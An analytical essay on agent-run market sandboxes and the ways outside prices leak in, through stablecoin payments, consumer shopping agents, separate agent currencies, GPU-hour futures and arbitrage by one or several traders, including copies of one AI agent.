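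Outside prices couldn't affect this market because the researchers generated all its prices. Arbitrage was impossible inside it too, because customers' agents could only buy and businesses' agents could only sell.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company let its model, Claude, trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees, who then met to exchange the goods. The agents had interviewed the employees beforehand about what they wanted to charge, so outside prices could influence the market from the start.

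Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods, though only one version was real. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, represented the seller and $38 when a smaller one, Haiku 4.5, did. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and the average price was about $20. A price gap between a sandbox and the outside could therefore partly reflect better bargaining on one side. Traders could profit from such a gap if goods could move across the boundary, but nobody could buy the bike in one of Anthropic's versions and sell it in another.

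### Payments in ordinary stablecoins

In x402, a system for small automatic payments, the money itself is open to everyone. A purchase works like this:

1. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a piece of data.
2. The website replies with the price.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in the stablecoin USDC.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

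Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million of these payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. But 21 percent of the payments, accounting for 54 percent of the value, were fictitious, meaning the money went back to the payer or around a closed loop. Another 64 percent of the payments stayed within a group of linked accounts. These may be a payment company's internal bookkeeping, but they are not evidence of independent customers.

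At most $20.3 million was genuine trade, and Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could name. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15.0 million in payments across several blockchains up to April 2026, excluding those Visa identified as tests or fakes. A newer system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

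The fictitious payments would also distort any measure of inside prices, because someone who pays themselves can choose any price. An index of x402 prices would need to exclude those payments.

According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer of its type. An agent paid through x402 can spend the USDC anywhere that accepts it. There is no separate currency for an operator to fix, tax or suspend, so traders who use x402 to profit from a price gap don't need to convert credits afterward.

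### Agents that shop with their owners' money

Consumer agents buy from the same shops as people. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. OpenAI's Dots can also make purchases through accounts that users connect. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, after limiting it to those paying $100.

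Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, notes that every user's Muse agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from others. This is a sandbox in the technical sense, but it doesn't separate prices, because the agent still pays real shops in ordinary money.

This could change as businesses start using agents too. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for customers' agents to deal directly with sellers' agents, and it plans to charge businesses a fee for sales that Muse helps to complete. If the fee were 5 percent, a shop that wanted $95 for a jacket would have to charge $100 through Muse. A customer could still buy the jacket for $95 on the shop's website, so only customers who don't compare the two prices would pay the $5 difference.

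### A separate currency for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own currency, to partly insulate the rest of the economy from their rapid trading. Owners could exchange it for ordinary money, for example to get a computing budget, but regulators would have to ensure these exchanges didn't defeat the purpose of the separation. People might supervise the exchanges.

The currency could also make access to resources fairer. If every user received the same amount, their agents could bid for computing power, datasets or a better place in a queue on equal terms. To stop one person from collecting many grants, the operator could require proof that each account belongs to a different human. But if users can sell the currency, those with more dollars can buy more of it, and the agents no longer bid on equal terms.

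Supervised exchange would give people time to stop a panic before agents turned all their credits into dollars. It would protect prices much less if goods could still cross, because traders could take their earnings out as goods, much as traders stuck with won in Korea could buy other coins. Suppose that outside, an hour on an H100 chip costs $2 and an hour on a newer B200 costs $4. Inside, they cost 200 and 300 credits, and moving an hour in either direction costs $0.10. A trader who can't convert any credits could:

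1. Rent three H100 hours outside for $6 and bring them in for $0.30.
2. Sell them for 600 credits.
3. Buy two B200 hours with the credits.
4. Take these out for $0.20 and sell them for $8.

The trader keeps $1.50. A person who approved every exchange of credits for dollars wouldn't see this trade, because it doesn't involve one. As traders repeated it, the B200's price inside the sandbox would rise relative to the H100's until it was about twice as high, as it is outside.

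The general level of credit prices could still rise or fall, because the trader would make the same profit if the hours cost 2,000 and 3,000 credits. So a separate currency can keep inflation among agents from affecting dollar prices, but it can't stop a shortage of one chip from changing that chip's price relative to others on both sides. To prevent that, the operator would have to restrict the transfer of hours across the boundary.

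### Seven things that could link prices

How strongly an item links the sandbox to the outside economy depends on whether it is the same on both sides and whether traders can transfer, store and redeem it. It may be redeemable for money or for a fixed amount of service.

| What agents trade | Same on both sides? | Transferable? | Storable? | Redeemable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for dollars, by approved customers |
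| Model-access credits | Yes, if they buy the same model | Usually not between accounts | Until they expire | For use of the model, usually not for cash |
| GPU-hours | Only with the same chip and rental terms | If the provider allows it | No | No |
| Data and software licences | Same file, perhaps different terms | If the licence allows it | Yes, but data can become outdated | No |
| Finished digital work | If the client accepts either version | Yes, but often useful to only one client | Yes | No |
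| Prediction-market contracts | Only with the same event and settlement rules | Rarely between platforms | Until the event | For a fixed sum if the bet wins |
| Physical goods | Yes | Yes, for the cost of delivery | Mostly | No |

Stablecoins do best on all four, but they link the money on the two sides more than the goods.

Finished work can cross the boundary even when the resources used to produce it can't. Suppose a client outside offers $30 for a translation, and an agent inside will do it for 1,800 credits, worth $18. A contractor can accept the order, hire the agent, deliver the file and keep $12. The main obstacle is checking the quality of the work. A seller of data or software, by contrast, can forbid resale and keep charging different prices inside and outside.

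Prediction-market prices can be compared across the boundary without an exchange rate between credits and dollars. If a contract that pays 100 credits costs 58 credits inside, and the same bet outside pays $1 and costs 61 cents, the implied probabilities differ by 3 percentage points. The comparison fails if the event affects the value of the credits. A bet that the operator will stop redeeming credits would pay the winner in credits that had just lost most of their value, so its price inside could be low even if the event was likely.

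Trade in physical goods can link prices inside and outside the sandbox only as fast as the goods can be delivered. The link is still strong for ordinary shopping, because an agent that can buy from normal shops has little reason to pay much more inside the sandbox.

### Reselling credits for AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models or cloud computing usually tie prepaid credits to one account and forbid resale. A holder can get around this by running a customer's requests through the account, which provides the service without transferring any credits.

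Reliable prices for such resales are scarce, but buyers would want a discount. Suppose a buyer thinks the provider has a 20 percent chance of closing the account, and expects to use 90 percent of the credits before they expire. A dollar of credit is then worth at most 72 cents to that buyer (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Steam's wallet funds are probably the closest measured case, and there the lock-in explains a discount of at most about a quarter on a typical item.

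Credits for a specific model can also lose value when better models appear. Forlini reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Suppose a credit entitles its holder to $7 of work by Astra. If Sol can do the same work for $1, few people will pay more than $1 for the credit. A credit worth $7 towards any model would buy seven times as much work as before. An operator that wants agents to save credits should therefore set their value in money rather than in work by one model.

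### Published prices for GPU-hours

Of the computing assets in the table, GPU-hours have the best public price data. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that an H100 price from the data company Ornn reached a record $2.94 on 25 May 2026, then fell by 3 to 9 percent.

Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, says in 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026) that two companies could pay very different prices for identical GPU time and be unable to tell which got the better deal. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the futures it plans will follow Silicon Data's indexes of hourly prices at smaller cloud companies. Prices inside a sandbox could match such an index and still differ from what customers of the largest cloud companies pay.

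Futures would let traders protect themselves against price changes while they serve both markets. Suppose a trader has promised to supply 730 hours inside the sandbox next month at a fixed price, and buys one futures contract at $2.74 an hour. If the outside price rises to $3.00, the trader gains about $190 on the contract. That covers the higher rent if the trader's own supplier raises its price by the same amount.

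The exchange company ICE and Ornn plan a rival contract that settles in cash, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). A trader could use it to bet on the price outside the sandbox but couldn't settle it by delivering GPU hours bought inside.

Futures also can't link GPU prices across time as they do for oil. If oil for delivery next month is expensive, a trader can buy oil today, store it and deliver it then. An unused GPU hour can't be stored, so the usual link between today's price and the futures price doesn't apply, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货*. But a firm can run non-urgent work when GPU hours are cheap and store the results.

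### When nobody can sell the credits

Credits can have a dollar value even if nobody can sell them or move anything bought with them to another owner. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 GPU hours a month, which cost $2 each outside. Its agent earns 20,000 credits inside, where an hour costs 200 credits, and uses them to do 100 hours of the firm's computing. The firm now rents only 900 hours outside and saves $200, so each credit is worth 1 cent to it. In general:

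value of a credit = outside price of a service / its inside price in credits

Airline miles work the same way. A traveller who uses 25,000 miles instead of buying a $300 ticket gets 1.2 cents of value from each mile, even if the airline forbids selling miles.

This also links relative prices inside the sandbox to those outside. Suppose a translation costs $10 outside and 1,000 credits inside, so a credit spent on translations also saves 1 cent. If the outside price of a GPU hour doubles to $4, a credit spent on GPU hours saves 2 cents. Owners who buy both will want their agents to spend more on GPU hours and less on translations. This raises the inside price of GPU hours relative to translations until a credit saves the same amount on either. If a translation still costs 1,000 credits, a GPU hour will then cost 400.

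Sellers also respond to outside prices. If an agent could earn $10 for a translation outside the sandbox, its owner has little reason to let it accept credits that save the owner less than $10.

This link depends on owners who would otherwise have bought or sold the service outside. If the firm's agent earned enough credits for 1,500 hours, only the first 1,000 would replace hours the firm had planned to rent, and the rest would be worth less to the firm. A student who would never pay $2 for a GPU hour might value the credits at much less than a cent each. The inside service must also be a good substitute for the outside one, and an hour that could only be used for work within the sandbox would not be.

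The link would be slow if owners took weeks to adjust their budgets. But an agent that could pay with either credits or its owner's card could compare the two before every purchase. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an agent market, but it follows from ordinary shopping decisions and needs no arbitrage.

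## How much one boundary-crossing agent can do

Owners who compare prices on both sides of a boundary can link those prices without arbitrage. Arbitrageurs link them more directly, and in the textbook account one arbitrageur is enough. *Arbitrage and Equilibrium* quotes Dybvig and Ross, who wrote in 1987 that "absence of arbitrage follows from individual rationality of a single agent".

A trader that can make a certain profit on one GPU hour would make a thousand times as much on a thousand hours at the same prices, so it keeps buying outside and selling inside until there is no profit left. In the GPU example, its trades would push the inside price from 230 credits to 210, where the 10-cent crossing cost equals the remaining gap between the inside and outside prices.

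This argument assumes that the trader has unlimited money, faces no risk, and ignores its own effect on prices. The last assumption is odd for a trader large enough to close the price gap alone.

### A trader who allows for its own effect on prices

Suppose the outside price stays at $2.00, and each hour that traders import per day lowers the inside price by 0.1 cents. A lone trader faces these choices:

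| Hours imported per day | Inside price | Profit per hour | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 credits | 15 cents | $7.50 |
| 100 | 220 credits | 10 cents | $10.00 |
| 150 | 215 credits | 5 cents | $7.50 |
| 200 | 210 credits | 0 | $0 |

It does best by importing 100 hours and leaving a gap of 20 cents.

Now suppose there are n identical traders. Call the starting gap G, the crossing cost c, and the amount by which each imported hour narrows the gap b. If each trader imports q hours, the remaining gap is G − bnq. One more hour earns a trader that gap minus c, but it also lowers the price of the q hours the trader already sells, which costs bq. The trader stops when the two are equal:

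G − bnq − c = bq, so q = (G − c) / (b × (n + 1))

Putting this q back into G − bnq gives:

remaining gap = (G + n × c) / (n + 1)

With G at 30 cents and c at 10 cents:

| Traders | Remaining gap | Hours per trader | Daily profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | 100 | $10.00 |
| 4 | 14 cents | 40 | $1.60 |
| 19 | 11 cents | 10 | $0.10 |

The formula assumes that traders choose quantities and accept whatever price results. If they posted prices instead, two traders might be enough to push the price down, provided each could supply the whole market. When one asked 220 credits, the other could take all its customers by asking 219, and they would keep undercutting each other until the price reached about 210. A lone trader would still charge 220.

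### Trading more than once

The one-day calculation may overstate a lone trader's power over things that people can keep. Fardeau (2011), in *Essays in Financial Economics*, models a few arbitrageurs who trade in two rounds. A lone trader who closes half the gap today has a reason to trade again tomorrow, because half the profit remains. Its customers therefore need less from it later, which weakens its power to hold the gap open. Fardeau notes that if trading were very frequent and had no end date, the gap would always be zero.

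One trader might therefore be enough for shares or tokens. But a GPU hour can be used only once, so the shortage returns the next day, and a customer with urgent work can't wait for a better price. A lone importer could probably keep the gap at 20 cents as long as the shortage lasted.

Even a lone trader that closes most of a price gap may do so slowly. In the model in *Gradual Arbitrage* (Oehmke, 2009), trading quickly moves prices against the trader, so a lone arbitrageur spreads its trades evenly over the available time. With the paper's illustrative values, it has closed half the gap by the midpoint and leaves 8 percent of it at the end. Three arbitrageurs have closed 96 percent by the midpoint, because each tries to trade before the others remove the profit.

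### Limited money and risk

The lone trader pays $2.10 for each imported hour, so 100 hours cost $210. If turning credits back into dollars takes a day, it needs at least $210 to import that much every day. For an AI agent, the limit may be a budget set by its owner rather than the owner's total wealth. In general, money limits a trader before its effect on prices does if:

money per day < cost per hour × (G − c) / (b × (n + 1))

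Four competing traders would each want to spend $84 a day. If each has only $42, they import 80 hours in total and leave a gap of 22 cents, which is larger than the gap a single trader with $210 would leave. With nineteen traders, a $42 budget is enough, because each wants to spend only $21. Fardeau's thesis has a similar result to the four-trader case in a fuller model, where a monopolist can build up capital from its profits and later trade more than competitors who are short of money.

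Extra money doesn't always help either. A lone trader with $400 still imports only 100 hours, and would import the same amount after losing $150. Fardeau (2020) likewise finds that when there are few arbitrageurs, a fall in their capital doesn't always make a market less liquid.

Risk can also make a lone trader keep prices apart. Makarov (2020) studies an arbitrageur in a thinly traded market that cares about short-term results as well as final profit. It can get through a bad period by buying more, which supports the price of what it already owns. But this can trap it in a position so large that the price stays wrong, even when other arbitrageurs are present. An agent whose owner checks its results every day might be tempted to do the same with a token, though not with GPU hours, which it can't accumulate.

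### Why more traders may not come

In the example, a second trader would cut the profit from $10 a day to $4.44 each. If maintaining a connection to the sandbox costs $5 a day, only one trader can afford to stay. In a sandbox a tenth the size, a lone trader would earn only $1 a day before that cost, so no trader would enter. In *Arbitrage and endogenous market integration*, Zigrand (1999) finds that lower entry costs usually bring markets together, but that price gaps last longer in shallow markets.

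The possibility of a rival can help close a price gap even if none arrives. In Fardeau's thesis, established arbitrageurs sometimes narrow a gap faster than they would like, so that a newcomer would earn too little to cover the cost of entering.

Traders may also avoid competing with each other. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2023), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Segmented Markets*, studied an almost riskless trade in American stock options that collects the money option owners lose when they fail to exercise before a dividend. Arbitrageurs entered only 57 percent of the profitable contracts, and half of those had only one arbitrageur. The study suggests that firms that meet repeatedly have learned to stay out of each other's markets without an explicit agreement, though clearing fees, the risk of costly errors or the trade's poor reputation could also explain the low entry. If four traders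 divided up a sandbox's goods this way, each good would have a single importer, and a GPU hour would cost 220 credits instead of 214.

### Who did the trading in practice

Most market data don't show who made each trade, but a leaked record from Mt. Gox, the dominant bitcoin exchange of the early 2010s, does. Saggese, Belmonte and colleagues (2021), in *Who are the arbitrageurs?*, searched the record for users who bought bitcoin with one currency and sold almost the same amount for another within five minutes. Someone might do this when the exchange's bitcoin prices implied an exchange rate between pounds and dollars that differed from the official one.

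They found 6,629 such trades by 440 users, about 0.6 percent of those active. The busiest user made 32.8 percent of the trades, and the next two made 12 and 10.4 percent. The 45 users who traded this way in at least three currencies made 89 percent of the trades and usually profited. The other 395 lost money on average after fees.

Arbitrage is concentrated in more recent markets too. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) identified 7.2 million arbitrage trades between ordinary crypto exchanges and exchanges that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Three traders accounted for about three-quarters of the volume over 19 months and for 90 percent by early 2025. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (2025) counted 9,064 addresses trading between blockchains, one of which accounted for more than a third of the volume. Trades took a median of 9 seconds when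 the trader already held tokens on both blockchains and 242 seconds when the trader had to transfer them, which favours traders with plenty of capital.

A few traders often do most of the arbitrage, as with the redemption of USDT, but no single trader did all of it in any of these markets. The studies also can't show how wide the price gaps would have been with fewer traders.

Alameda Research, the trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2017, looks more like a lone trader. Bitcoin cost roughly 10 percent more in Japan than in the United States, but Japanese regulations and banking laws made the arbitrage almost impossible, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Risky Japan Trade Seeded a Crypto Empire* (2023). Bloomberg's *Crypto Quant Shop With Ties to FTX Powers Bankman-Fried's Empire* (2022) reports that Alameda moved $15 million a day at its peak, making $1.5 million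 a day, and earned about $20 million in total before the price gap disappeared within weeks. The Daily Hodl's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX/Alameda Empire Faced Turbulence Years Before Implosion* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Alameda earned $10 million to $30 million.

Alameda's case suggests that one determined firm can get through a barrier that stops most others, but these figures don't show that the firm closed the gap. A profit of $1.5 million on $15 million is 10 percent, so even at its peak Alameda's trading seems to have left most of the gap open. Makarov and Schoar found that bitcoin gaps opened and closed in many countries at once, which suggests that falling demand or other traders may have closed this one.

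### Many copies of one agent

Successful software agents are easy to copy, so the skill that distinguished a few Mt. Gox users could spread quickly among AI agents. But if nineteen copies work for one owner and maximise that owner's total profit, they count as one trader in the formula. Together they will import 100 hours and leave the gap at 20 cents. An operator that licenses traders to cross the boundary should therefore count all of an owner's agents as one trader.

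Copies with different owners can compete like any other traders if each accounts for the others' trades. If four copies each traded as if it were the only one, they would import 400 hours in total, the inside price would fall to 190 credits, and each owner would lose $20. If each copy instead reasoned that the others would make the same choice it did, each would import 25 hours, leaving the price gap at 20 cents. Each owner would earn $2.50, compared with $1.60 from competing. Both outcomes are inferences from the model, and nobody seems to have tested them with agents trading across a real boundary.

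Some evidence suggests that AI agents behave too much alike. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Ballestero and colleagues found that language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded being different, while people varied theirs. Agents like these might all import GPU hours while nobody imported datasets. Falling profits on GPU hours could eventually push some of them into other goods. In the paper's own simulated freight market, where prices and capacity responded to the agents, the market's rules determined whether agents kept crowding into the same choices.

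Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. If N agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and using up to 40 agents hardly changed that number. Combining different models raised it to about 2.2. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than usual. Using stronger models might not make errors less alike. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak ones from the same company.

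These results concern independent judgement, not competition. Nineteen copies with different owners could compete hard for GPU hours and still all make the same mistake about whether two chips are equivalent.

### Linked but not equal

A lone trader is enough to link prices. If the outside price rises by 10 cents, the starting gap G shrinks by 10 cents, so the remaining gap shrinks by 10 / (n + 1) cents and the inside price rises by the rest:

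pass-through = n / (n + 1)

With one trader, half of the change in the outside price appears inside. This rises to 80 percent with four traders and 95 percent with nineteen. Traders also soften shocks inside the sandbox. If a data centre broke down and the inside price would otherwise reach 300 credits, one trader would bring it down to 255 and nineteen to about 215. It would fall to 210 only if traders competed until none of them made a profit.

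But a link that depends on one trader can disappear suddenly. The trader's owner might cut its budget, or losses on other investments might force it to sell its holdings. Without the trader, the inside price would rise only from 220 to 230 credits in normal times, but from 255 to 300 during the breakdown, when people inside most needed the imports.

*The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2015) finds that when arbitrageurs lose capital, their trades become more profitable, which lets them gradually rebuild it. If the lone trader lost half of its $210, it could import only 50 hours a day, but it would earn 15 cents on each instead of 10. If it reinvested everything, it would be back to 100 hours a day in about 12 days.

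With nineteen independent traders, losing one would widen the gap by less than a tenth of a cent. Nineteen copies of one model may not offer the same protection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents using the same model can all fail on the same input. If all nineteen failed at once, the inside price would jump from 211 to 230 credits, almost twice the increase that occurs when a market's only trader stops.
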